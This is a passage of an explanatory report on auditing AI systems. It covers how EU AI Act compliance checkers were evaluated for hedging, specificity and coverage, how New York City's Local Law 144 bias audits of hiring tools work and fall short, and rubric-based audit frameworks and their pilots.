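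Reports from Statworx's AI Act Quick Check averaged 46 words, while those from a checker called ARQNXS averaged 1,023. All eight questionnaires produced a risk level and some obligations, but only four established the user's role under the Act in their reports. Without the role, a report can list obligations that don't apply to the user. For example, an employer that buys a CV screener could receive a list of duties that only the vendor can carry out, and miss its own duty to monitor the system.

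### Measuring whether a report is clear and practical

Tao and colleagues measured how uncertain the reports' wording was and how often the reports included instructions for users. They measured uncertainty with the **hedge sentence rate**, the share of a report's sentences that contain at least one uncertainty cue, such as "may". Their software searched for 213 such cues.

One report on the general-purpose model, for example, included the warning that "obligations on high risk AI systems may apply directly or indirectly". The word "may" makes this a hedged sentence. The measure counts sentences, so a sentence with five such cues would still count only once. About half of the sentences in that report were hedged (a rate of 0.522).

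On average across the 48 reports, a proportion of 0.650 of sentences, or roughly two in three, contained a cue. In collections of scientific writing annotated for the same purpose, the proportion was between 0.13 and 0.23. Caution serves different purposes in scientific writing and in compliance tools' reports, so this comparison gives only a rough sense of scale.

Statworx had the highest average score, at 0.917, and TÜV's Risk Navigator had the lowest, at 0.339. Individual checkers' scores need careful interpretation. For example, Statworx's reports were only about three sentences long, so one cautious sentence could change a score by 30 percentage points.

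Among the scenarios, reports on the CV screener had the lowest average rate, 0.494. Those on the spam filter averaged 0.730, although official EU material describes spam filters as posing minimal or no risk. If caution reflected legal difficulty, one would expect the spam filter reports to have the lower rate. Perhaps reports on high-risk systems contain more plain statements of duties, which lower the rate of cautious sentences.

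Some hedging is legally correct, because the answer can depend on facts that the checker doesn't have. Tao and colleagues recommend that a report state its current conclusion, name the missing fact and explain how the answer would change. A good report on patient-sorting software might read: "Based on your answers, this software is not high-risk, but it could be if a wrong ordering would endanger a patient." The word "could" would count against this sentence, even though the vendor can learn from it exactly what to find out, because the measure can't distinguish useful hedging from vague hedging.

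The second measure, **keyword loss of specificity**, concerns sentences with directive words such as "must", "should" or "need". It is the share of these sentences that do not give an instruction:

loss = (sentences with a directive word that are not instructions) / (all sentences with a directive word)

A score of 0 means that every such sentence is an instruction, and a score of 1 means that none is.

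One report on the shop's chatbot contained the sentence "You need to follow these transparency obligations under Article 50, point 2". It enters the calculation because it contains the word "need". The researchers classed it as a statement of an obligation because it gives no step that the shop's developer could carry out, so it adds to the loss. A report on the emotion-recognition system included the advice "you need to reconsider your usage", either by moving to a different application area or by limiting the use to certain cases. The researchers counted this as an instruction even though the advice is fairly thin, so their standard was not very demanding.

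Across all reports, 220 sentences contained a directive word and 168 of them were not instructions, a pooled loss of 0.764. Averaging the individual reports' scores gives a higher figure, 0.840, because a report with one such sentence then counts as much as a report with 20. An earlier study found a pooled loss of 0.669 in 15 information-security policies and called that poor.

The result depends heavily on what counts as actionable. If statements of obligations count too, including the duty to train staff in AI, the pooled loss falls to 0.150. That makes it possible to divide the 220 sentences into three groups:

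| Type of sentence | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an instruction | 52 | 24% |
| States a duty without a procedure | 135 | 61% |
| Does neither | 33 | 15% |

Most directive sentences therefore tell users something about the law but leave them to work out how to comply. The makers of some checkers promised only this. TÜV, for example, advertises its tool as a way to classify risk.

The measure also misses some clear advice. An employer can understand "this practice is banned" even though the sentence has no directive word such as "must". Eight of the 48 reports contained no directive words and so received no score, including half of the reports on the prohibited emotion-recognition system.

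### Why classification is easier to automate than evidence

Tao and colleagues also checked which of 18 articles of the Act each of the 12 checkers covered. The pattern is clearest when the eight questionnaires have their own column:

| Provision | All 12 checkers | The 8 questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | 10 | 8 |
| High-risk classification (Article 6) | 10 | 8 |
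| Risk management (Article 9) | 5 | 1 |
| Data governance (Article 10) | 5 | 1 |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | 5 | 1 |
| Record-keeping (Article 12) | 4 | 1 |
| Information for deployers (Article 13) | 5 | 1 |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | 5 | 1 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | 4 | 0 |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | 3 | 1 |

The triage vendor could use any of the questionnaires to find out whether its tool might be high-risk. None of them would help with the requirement for appropriate accuracy, where the 40 missed patients would be relevant.

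Classification suits a questionnaire because it depends mostly on a few facts that the user already knows. The CV company knows that its product uses AI, that it sells the product in the EU and that customers use it for recruitment. Those three answers lead to a provisional label of "high-risk". The Act has a branching structure, so a programmer can copy much of it into a questionnaire. The European Commission has also published guidance with examples for some of the harder branches.

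Questionnaire answers don't provide the evidence needed to check compliance. Suppose the triage vendor had to answer "Does your system achieve an appropriate level of accuracy?" With its 94%, it would honestly answer yes. To check that answer, the software would need the test cases, the correct labels, the system's outputs and a pass mark. To check record-keeping, it would need the logs. It would also have to repeat these checks when the vendor changed the model, whereas the "high-risk" label would probably stay the same.

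Most of the checkers rely entirely on what users enter. Tao and colleagues found no explicit check for incomplete or inconsistent answers in any of the 12. ARQNXS, the only questionnaire to cover most of Articles 9 to 15, also produces a compliance score. It isn't always clear what such scores are based on, and a score calculated from a company's own answers reflects only what the company reported.

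The two technical tools come closer to examining evidence than the questionnaires do. COMPL-AI converts a model's benchmark results into scores for legal requirements such as resilience to cyberattacks. AI Compliance Verifier compares a model's documentation with a checklist derived from the Act and lists what is missing. Unlike the questionnaires, neither tool classifies a system's risk. Both also require more technical skill, which many small companies lack. Comparing documentation with a checklist can reveal that a section on accuracy is missing, but not that the figures in an existing section are wrong.

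These coverage figures measure which provisions a checker addresses, not whether it addresses them correctly. The researchers did not determine the correct legal answer for every output, because it can depend on details and exceptions not included in the scenarios. The two chat-based checkers have high coverage partly because they can discuss almost any article a user brings up.

### Mistakes in classification

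Checkers get even the easier task wrong when their questions leave out a legal qualification. The Act's ban on real-time biometric identification covers its use by police and other law enforcement in public places. TÜV's checker offered "real-time biometric identification" as an answer without this context and immediately labelled the system prohibited if anyone selected it. To continue, a private company with such a system had to select the inaccurate answer "none of the practices mentioned". A checker from the company TRAIL avoided the problem by specifying public places and law enforcement in the question.

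Chat-based checkers can also be inconsistent. Given the same prompt, EU AI Act Insight, which runs on OpenAI's models, wrongly classified a system as prohibited when it used GPT-4o but correctly classified it as high-risk when it used GPT-5. In another conversation, it changed its answer from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected. The user was right in this case, but a company could object in the same way to a correct answer it disliked.

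OpenAI has since released much stronger models, which may no longer make these errors. But an auditor may still be unable to reproduce an answer from a model that is no longer in use.

Changes in the law create a similar problem for all checkers. The researchers selected their sample about ten months before the July 2026 amendments, which narrowed the definition of a safety component and postponed the high-risk rules. A questionnaire that has not been updated since then could now give the wrong label or deadline. Tao and colleagues suggest that providers keep a versioned record of the legal rules behind their checkers, which would let users see which version of the Act an answer is based on.

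### Using a checker's report in an audit

A provider that considers its hiring tool not to be high-risk has to document why, and it could include a checker's report in that documentation. But the provider benefits from the lower classification, and it can leave out a fact, choose a vaguer description or answer the questions again until the result improves. The report alone would not show how many times the provider had tried.

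Tao and colleagues worry that weak reports give honest users a false sense of compliance too. This is plausible, but they did not observe any companies using the checkers, and six of the eight questionnaires came with a disclaimer. They advise companies to use checkers for initial orientation, not as evidence of compliance. A company should also find out what happens to the information it enters, because a useful description of an unreleased product may include trade secrets.

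An auditor can still get some use from a checker if the company saved its answers as well as the result. Tao and colleagues recommend that checkers export the facts entered, the assumptions made and the path to the conclusion. The auditor could then compare each answer with the real system, change the doubtful ones and see whether the label changes. If the CV company had described its product as "administrative support", the auditor could enter "ranks job applicants" instead.

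## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers who use certain hiring software to have a yearly audit comparing how it treats the sexes and racial and ethnic groups. Most audit frameworks leave the choice of measurement open, but the city's rules prescribe the calculation, so an engineer can run the test without first deciding which definition of fairness is right. If vague metrics were the main problem with AI audits, these audits should work fairly well.

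### Who needs an audit and what becomes public

An employer or employment agency that uses a hiring tool must make sure the tool has been audited within the past year. The vendor of a CV screener, for example, may commission an audit and share it with customers, but each customer remains responsible for making sure there is one. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's Q&A document *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law applies to jobs based at least part-time at an office in the city and to fully remote jobs attached to such an office. It also applies to employment agencies in the city.

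Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit in the jobs section of its website. The department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the summary to give the audit's date, the source of the data, and each group's number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio. The summary must also give the number of people whose sex or ethnicity is unknown. The employer must give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it uses such a tool. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

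Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting, so an employer can't easily work out what ignoring the law would cost.

### Which tools count

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. Under the final rule, a tool does this if the employer uses its output in one of three ways. The examples come from the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), a set of slides for auditors:

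- The output is the only factor, as when software alone determines who gets an interview.
- The output has more weight than any other factor, as when a software score counts for more than the recruiters' scores.
- The output overrules another conclusion, as when recruiters pick ten people to interview and software then removes those who are not a "good fit".

Suppose an employer ranks applicants by a weighted average. If the software's score counts for 40% and two recruiters' ratings count for 30% each, the employer needs an audit. If the score and a single recruiter's rating count for 50% each, the score no longer outweighs every other factor, and the employer apparently doesn't need one. But the software may still determine almost the whole ranking if the recruiter gives nearly everybody 7 out of 10, because most applicants' averages then differ only by the software's score.

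Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, as Wright and colleagues note. An outsider can't see the weights, and the employer makes this judgement itself and doesn't have to publish it.

The law also leaves out software that searches a database of CVs or invites people to apply, because those people haven't yet applied for a specific job. A tool that invited mostly men would need no audit, and an audit of the CV screener used afterwards might find that it treated the women who did apply as well as the men.

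### The impact ratio

For a tool that selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often:

impact ratio = (group's selection rate) / (highest selection rate of any group)

Suppose an employer's software selects 200 of 500 men and 150 of 500 women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Asian women.

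Some of these combinations are very small. In one example in the city's rule, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives them a ratio of 0.79, the lowest in the audit. If it had selected one more, their ratio would have been 0.90. The rule lets auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, though they must still report its size and selection rate. This avoids some meaningless numbers but hides results for the same few groups every time. Wright and colleagues found that auditors had omitted 20% of impact ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

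Many tools give applicants a score instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants, calculates the share of each group that scored above it, and divides each share by the highest one. This ratio can miss a large disparity if the employer interviews only the top few applicants. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, the women's ratio is 1.00, which means the two groups' shares are equal. But if the 20 highest scores belong to 16 men and 4 women, and the employer interviews only those 20, women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate.

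Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) made this objection in *Local Law 144* before the rule took effect. They argued that both the above-median ratio and the comparison of average scores in an earlier draft of the rule could miss differences elsewhere in the distribution. They worked for Holistic AI, which sells bias audits, but anyone can check the argument with invented numbers like these. An auditor could fix the problem by also calculating selection rates at the employer's actual cut-off. The rule sets only minimum requirements, so it allows this extra calculation but doesn't require it.

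### Pooled and missing data

An audit normally uses records of how the tool treated real applicants, and these may come from several employers. Suppose Employer B uses the same software as Employer A:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 200 of 500 (40%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Employer B | 100 of 500 (20%) | 110 of 500 (22%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 260 of 1,000 (26%) | 0.87 |

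Employer A may rely on the pooled audit as long as it gave the auditor its own data, even if it has enough applicants for an audit of its own. It may therefore in effect choose between publishing its own ratio of 0.75 and the pooled ratio of 0.87. A woman who applies to Employer A and reads the pooled summary would not learn that its software selects women at three-quarters of the men's rate.

Pooling employers' data can also create a gap between men and women that no single employer has. Suppose one employer's software selects half of the men and half of the women who apply, and another's selects a tenth of each. If 800 men and 200 women apply to the first employer, and 200 men and 800 women to the second, the pooled selection rates are 42% for men and 18% for women, which gives women a ratio of 0.43.

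Allowing employers to pool data makes sense when an employer has too few applicants for a useful test, or has never used the tool and so has no records. A large employer with years of data has neither problem, and a summary could show each employer's ratio next to the pooled one.

Missing demographic data can also distort the ratio. Suppose the software selects 200 of 500 men and 170 of 500 women, a ratio of 0.85. It also assesses 100 men and 100 women who didn't state their sex, and selects 40 of those men and 20 of those women. Including them lowers the ratio to 0.79. The published summary must state that 200 people were left out, but it doesn't have to state how many of them were selected. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed the published audits and showed that many tools' ratios could fall below 0.8 after accounting for missing data.

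In its answers, the department prohibits auditors from using inferred demographic data to fill the gap, the practice for which the ICO criticised British recruitment firms. Lam and colleagues report that the city's regulators suggested, in conversation, an exception for test data, which an auditor may use when there are too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit. The department has set no requirements for test data and no standard of statistical significance, so the auditor decides when the normal data rules apply, even though the law fixes the formula.

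### An audit without a pass mark

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer complies by obtaining the audit, publishing the summary and giving notice, whatever the ratios are. The city's rule includes a hypothetical audit of a tool that scores "culture fit", in which the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33. The law would not stop an employer from using that tool, although using it could still violate other laws against discrimination.

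The audits have no pass mark, so readers tend to apply the four-fifths rule from US federal guidelines, which generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method harms a group. But the federal agency that enforces discrimination law calls this "merely a rule of thumb", and the rule doesn't account for sample size. Employer A's ratio of 0.75 comes from 1,000 applicants. If the tool selected men and women at the same rate, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 0.1% of the time. If it had selected 20 of 50 men and 15 of 50 women, the ratio would be the same, but chance would produce such a gap about 30% of the time.

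The city expected published audits to take the place of a pass mark, since applicants could avoid biased tools and employers would want better ones. For this to work, applicants have to find and understand the audits. An employer with a low ratio also has a good reason not to publish, because the summary could help somebody sue.

### The search for published audits

Wright and colleagues tested how easily applicants could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers, and found two more audits.

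| | Employers searched | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without such openings at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 of the 391 employers had posted both. The other 380 didn't necessarily break the law. Some might use no such tool, might have decided that their tool doesn't "substantially assist", or might have sent notices by email. Others might never have heard of the law or might have hidden a bad result. Wright and colleagues use the term **null compliance** for cases where an outsider finds no evidence of compliance but can't tell whether the employer had to comply. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

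The finding that 5% of employers posted audits is not a reliable estimate for the city as a whole. Most of the employers had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The researchers also included employers whose audits they had already found in a pilot study, which probably raised the figure. But the students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants.

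Even the published documents could be confusing. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying it believed the law did not cover its tool. In other statements that students mistook for notices, employers said that they did not use such tools or did not rely on them alone.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found more, collecting 44 reports that covered 116 audits by early November 2024, after hundreds of hours of work. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. The city keeps no public register of the audits, and some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, so the old results were lost unless somebody had saved a copy.

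### Results that employers don't publish

Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. (The paper gives the share above 0.8 as 96%, but these counts make it nearly 98%.) The researchers doubt that this low count means most hiring tools meet the four-fifths rule, partly because auditors interviewed for a companion project said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, do not.

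That project was a collaboration between the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, and Data & Society, an American one. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024) reports 15 interviews with 17 practitioners and experts, most of them from firms that offered audits or related services under the law. (Its methods section reverses the two numbers, and *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) gives 16 interviewees.) Several auditors said clients had paid for audits and then decided not to publish them. An interviewee with experience at a vendor said everyone was scared to publish a ratio below 0.8 because it was "basically grounds for a lawsuit".

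The interviews and the published ratios together make selective publication quite likely. Neither shows how common it is, because the auditors were describing their own clients and pooled data could also have raised some ratios. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, but the employer may have stopped using the tool in the city.

Interviewees told Groves that the calculation was fairly easy but getting the data was hard. Many employers didn't record applicants' sex or ethnicity, and some thought this meant they could not be biased. Auditors often had to persuade both the employer and the vendor to hand over records, and one said they had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. Some auditors inferred sex and ethnicity from names, despite the prohibition. One client had assumed that men and women were evenly split in all its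 selection rates. Applying that assumption to both the applicants and the people selected gives a ratio of 1.00 for any tool, including one that rejects every woman.

The interviewees also described some benefits of the law. They liked having a standard test, and they said the law had led some companies to adopt broader responsible AI practices. One interviewee defended the law as a "first pancake", meaning a first attempt that people don't expect to turn out well.

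### Checking more than the arithmetic

An auditor who wants to do more than divide one rate by another needs further criteria. Lam and colleagues wrote a set for this law and have used it in paid audits since 2022. It has 14 main criteria in three parts:

- **The impact analysis** (eight criteria) covers the definition of the tool, the data set, the groups, the meaning of "selected", the impact ratios and their statistical significance.
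- **Governance** (three criteria) requires a person or committee that is accountable for the risk of bias and has evidence of having done the job.
- **Risk assessment** (three criteria) requires the company to have identified and evaluated the ways its tool could be biased.

The company does the calculations and submits evidence, which the auditor checks. The sub-criteria require the company to disclose every setting that affects who passes, justify the default values and state which settings it used in the analysis. For example, a CV screener may let each customer set the minimum score for an interview. Without these requirements, the company could test the software at a score where men and women do equally well and sell it to customers who use another. If a group's ratio is below 0.8, the company must explain why that group is at a disadvantage. It must also report how uncertain the ratios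 are.

These criteria would catch several of the problems described above, but they go well beyond the law, which requires only the calculations. They also set no minimum ratio, so a company could satisfy them with a ratio of 0.75 and a good explanation, and an auditor would have to judge whether the explanation was good.

A company that dislikes such questions can hire a different auditor. Lam and colleagues warn of **opinion shopping**, in which companies look for the auditor most likely to give them a favourable result. The law bars auditors who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, who work for the employer or vendor, or who have a financial interest in either. It doesn't require auditors to have any training or approval, and the city keeps no list of approved auditors. An audit firm that adopted stricter independence rules could lose clients to firms that met only the minimum.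 Lam and colleagues sell a relatively demanding audit, so they would benefit if the law required their competitors to do the same. But the incentive they describe is real, and it resembles the pressure to approve that staff in Ireland and the UK described in the 2025 interviews.

Although no audit can fail, a client can still gain from opinion shopping, because an auditor can accept a convenient definition of "selected", a favourable pool of employers or weak test data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the city's rules let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

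### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. Among this report's sources, Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* gives the fullest account of the audit. Their firm, DCI, sells help with bias audits, so it would benefit from stronger enforcement.

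The city relied mainly on complaints and received very few. To find out why, the state's auditors called the city's 311 information line and posed as people with complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in 75% of these calls, the complaint never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Even if 311 routed every complaint correctly, it would help only people who suspected that software had assessed them, and they have little reason to suspect this when an employer breaks the notice rule.

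The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and it found one case of possible non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. These violations are unproven, and a single company could account for several, but the difference is still large. DLA Piper reports that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

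These 32 companies had all published something, so they were probably among the more compliant. The comparison provides no direct evidence about employers that had published no audit, including those that had wrongly decided their tools weren't covered.

Timko and Schmidt report that the department saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether audits are renewed each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of tools in its investigations. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all 17 potential violations.

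The department's refusal to look beyond complaints seems the most serious problem, because employers who publish nothing go largely unchecked. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but the state's auditors, as Timko and Schmidt summarise them, concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the city rarely uses it.

The law was still in effect in August 2026, when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) listed the state's audit among the main recent developments in regulating AI at work. It also listed an Illinois law, in effect since January 2026, that prohibits discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and requires notice. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools affect employees. The study could supply some of the missing information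 about who uses such tools, but the law does not set a new standard for the audits.

### What the fixed formula settled

The formula solved the engineer's problem because two auditors given the same table of applicants' sex, ethnicity and results will calculate the same impact ratios. Readers can also compare the ratios for two tools if the data are similar. Few of the frameworks discussed so far make this possible. But the audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool that rejected every applicant over 50 could still have perfect ratios.

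The formula removed judgement from the calculation, but employers still decide whether a tool is covered, and employers and auditors still decide which data to use. The city's department and the state's auditors reached very different conclusions about how well the same 32 companies had complied.

Requiring a precise number may have made some of this worse, because a published ratio of 0.75 could help an applicant's lawyer far more than a vague statement that a tool is "fair". Wright and colleagues calculate that a year of fines would total at most $547,500, assuming one violation a day, and that a discrimination case can cost much more. An employer that expects a low ratio therefore has a strong reason to decide that its software doesn't "substantially assist" hiring decisions.

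It is hard to tell from this case whether precise criteria improve audits, because the city introduced the formula together with a loose definition of the tools covered, compulsory publication and weak enforcement. Nobody has compared the law with a similar one that had a vaguer metric. It is also unknown whether hiring in the city has become fairer, since null compliance hides how many tools are in use and most of their results.

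Groves recommends a public register of audits, as do Gerchick and colleagues. A register would make the published results easier to find and preserve, but it would not reveal which employers had decided they needed no audit. To address this, the city could require those employers to record their reasons and show them to the department on request. The EU's AI Act has a similar requirement for providers who conclude that a system with a listed use is not high-risk.

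## Rubrics, interview protocols and shared risk lists

New York City specified one calculation but not how to make the judgements around it. Others have tried to standardise those judgements, so that two auditors examining the same system would ask similar questions, accept similar evidence and reach the same grade. One of the most complete attempts is Kim and colleagues' assurance framework, which gives outside auditors an interview script, a grading rubric and a report template.

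### From roles to an overall rating

The auditor first finds the people behind six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and impacted communities. For the invented triage tool, these might be the hospital's managers, the doctors who defined "urgent", the vendor's engineers, the staff who installed the tool, the nurses and the patients. One person can have several roles. The auditor then records how involved each role was at each lifecycle stage in a grid, which shows whom to question about each stage. Kim and colleagues leave the grid's cells blank because the answers differ between systems.

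The auditor then interviews each person. Everybody answers some common questions, such as what they were responsible for and what they would change, and the other questions depend on their role. Leaders explain which alternatives to AI they considered and what would make them shut the system down, deployers explain how they would know when to return to an earlier version, and end-users explain how they turn the output into a decision. The auditor also collects the data, code, models and documentation.

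The rubric, called a maturity matrix, describes several levels of practice for each thing the auditor assesses. The report template lists 41 subcategories. Each gets one grade for the process the team followed, based on the interviews, and one for the outcome, based on the records, which makes 82 grades in all. The possible grades are Lagging, Basic, Intermediate and Industry-Leading.

Finally, the auditor converts the grades into a rating for each stage:

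| What the auditor found in the stage | Rating |
|---|---|
| Something the auditor could not grade for lack of access | 1: inadequate access |
| At least one Lagging grade | 2: falls short of baseline expectations |
| At least one Basic grade and none lower | 3: meets the baseline, without evidence of best practice |
| Only Intermediate or Industry-Leading grades | 4: meets best practice and state-of-the-art standards |

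The whole system receives the lowest rating of any stage. This rule settles what to conclude when a system does well on one measure and badly on another, which the EU's AI Act leaves open. A company can't use a good average to hide a weak stage, and two auditors who agree on all 82 grades will also agree on the conclusion.

The rule also gives a company that is missing one record the same overall rating as a company that refused to hand over anything. A company that expects a Lagging grade may prefer to withhold the evidence, since "inadequate access" sounds less damning than "lack of compliance". The rule also allows a system to earn the top rating, which mentions the state of the art, without a single Industry-Leading grade.

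### Words that still need judgement

One row of the matrix concerns what happens if the system causes harm. In simplified form, it looks like this:

| Grade | Process: what the team planned | Outcome: what exists |
|---|---|---|
| Lagging | Nothing | No way to respond |
| Basic | A few responses, perhaps without the option of switching the system off | Basic safeguards, and a way back to an earlier version that may be untested or have nobody in charge of it |
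| Intermediate | Responses to the likeliest and most harmful situations, including switching off and overruling the system | A response plan with assigned roles, automatic alerts and a tested way back |
| Industry-Leading | Responses to a "sufficient number" of situations | All of this, with real-time alerts and logs of incidents and decisions |

Suppose the hospital has a plan for going back to sorting patients without the tool, rehearsed it in March, and has named a duty manager who can order the switch. An auditor can confirm all of this from records, so the outcome column is much more definite than a demand for "appropriate" safeguards.

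But suppose the only automatic alert is for software crashes. One auditor might accept this as automatic monitoring and grade the outcome Intermediate. Another might object that an alert should detect harm, which here mostly means missed patients, and grade the outcome Basic. If the tool's other grades are all Intermediate, only the first auditor will give the system the top rating.

The process column is vaguer. To identify the most likely and most harmful situations, an auditor has to weigh common but minor harms against rare but severe ones, and the row doesn't specify how many situations are enough. The missing number matters less than it seems to, because Intermediate and Industry-Leading count equally towards the overall rating.

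Other rows leave more to the auditor's judgement. In the row on whether the system fits the way the organisation already works, the top two process grades have nearly the same description, except that an Intermediate team could still learn more, for example by asking additional people. There is always somebody else to ask, so the auditor has to decide when a team has asked enough people. In the outcome grades for a system's purpose, Basic describes a case that seems reasonable on the surface although "it may be easy to poke holes at it", so the grade depends partly on how good the auditor is at finding flaws.

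The rubric also sets no minimum recall for the triage tool. To reach the top process grade for its purpose, a team should work out how much better than current practice the system needs to be, but the team chooses the figure. The 40 urgent patients the tool misses may therefore count against it only if the hospital set a target that the tool doesn't meet.

### Two pilots and six experts

Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two real systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. The first was a private firm's tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already decommissioned. They interviewed four people who had worked on it. The second was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed seven people there, three of them end-users. They interviewed nobody from the affected communities in either case.

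The interviews revealed some serious problems. The leader on the tagging project said it came from the "aggressiveness" of the business to show that it was doing something with AI, and there had been little evidence that the project was technically feasible. The developers had not properly consulted the people whose daily work the tool was meant to support. The designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for", and the firm never deployed the tool. In the housing project, an end-user wanted to know how the model affected people further down the line but had no way to find out.

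Staff turnover had also left gaps in the record. Three different teams had worked on the housing tool, and one participant struggled to answer questions about stages from long ago. Kim and colleagues conclude that if an organisation can do only one assessment, it should probably do it at the start, when people still remember their reasons and the project is easy to cancel.

These findings suggest that the interview script is useful, but they provide much less support for the rubric. The researchers built the matrix partly from what they had learned in the first pilot, so applying it to the same system was not an independent test. They collected no data, performance figures or documentation from either system, so they could not properly test the outcome half of the matrix. Under the framework's own rules, both systems would apparently have ended up with "inadequate access". A good interviewer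 with no rubric might also have heard the same complaints, so it is unclear how much the framework contributed. Kim and colleagues describe their evidence as exploratory and say a real test of effectiveness would follow organisations for years and compare them with others that didn't use the framework.

Some participants without a technical background struggled with the questions. One end-user in the housing project understood the framework in theory but found it so far from their usual way of thinking that they doubted they had been helpful. They also thought that people in need of housing might not understand the questions at all. This is a problem because the method's main advantage over older tools is that it includes end-users and affected communities.

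The six experts worked in finance, the car industry and a non-profit. They watched a short presentation of the framework but did not use it themselves. Most found it comprehensive, but they disagreed about how reliably people would apply it. Two expected few errors and thought experienced auditors would easily recover from them. Three expected errors from differences in auditors' skills, inconsistent judgements, or not knowing in advance what information an audit would need. One of the three said such errors could be "quite severe".

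The project's funders included a university centre sponsored by PwC, which sells assurance services and could gain from a standard method. But the paper discusses the framework's weaknesses fairly openly and reports the experts' doubts.

### Choosing what to examine

Working through 82 grades takes time, and participants in the pilots and expert interviews worried about the cost. An auditor with a smaller budget has to leave something out, and what they leave out can determine the audit's result.

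Sewandono (2023), in *Auditing Artificial Intelligence*, a master's thesis at TU Delft, proposes a procedure for merging questions from existing frameworks into one list. Three auditors at a large accountancy firm in the Netherlands had said they usually assembled a new list of questions from various frameworks for each client, and two of them found it hard to tell which questions were relevant. Sewandono collected 595 questions from 14 frameworks, removed duplicates and sorted the rest under the seven principles in the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. The merged list has 245 entries, and some questions appear under more than one principle. Eighty entries concern technical robustness and safety, while 13 concern society and the environment.

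To shorten this list, the auditor borrows a method from sustainability reporting. The auditor studies the system, chooses a group whose perspective to take, such as the people whose data the system processes, and asks that group to rank the seven principles. The audit consists of the questions under the highest-ranked principles. The auditor manages the whole process because a client could otherwise limit the audit to its known strengths.

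Sewandono tried this on Public Eye, a system that counts people in camera images so that Amsterdam's crowd managers can act against overcrowding. Twenty people at one of the sites ranked the principles. Privacy, transparency and fairness ranked highest, and the audit questions came from those three. The trial ended at that stage because the city wanted control over which findings became public.

The result shows a weakness of the method, which is that people can say what they care about but may not know where a system is likely to fail. Technical robustness, which includes whether a system performs at its defined acceptable level, didn't make the list. An audit limited to the other three principles could therefore overlook whether Public Eye counts people correctly, which the crowd managers depend on. Fairness did make the list, although Sewandono thought that an auditor who knew the system's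 design would see little risk of bias.

The ranking also depended on who answered. The five people who came often, for work or because they lived nearby, ranked technical robustness third, while the occasional visitors ranked it fifth. Five of the 20 gave conflicting answers, though leaving them out made little difference. The procedure makes clear who sets the scope and how, but the auditor still decides whom to ask and how many principles to keep.

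### Specifying the records

Once the scope is settled, an auditor needs to know what to request. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, covers this in detail for organisations that, like the hospital, use AI services from others. It is organised by controls, which are safeguards the organisation should have. Each control has a short specification, followed by numbered checks for the auditor.

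Many of the checks are clear-cut, such as whether the organisation has cancelled a departing employee's access to the AI service, or whether an independent assessment has taken place in the past year. For training, the auditor looks at records and interviews staff, for example by asking a product manager how they check AI-generated content. A compliance officer could use a list of these checks to prepare for an audit months in advance, which would help with the poor records that many auditors complain about.

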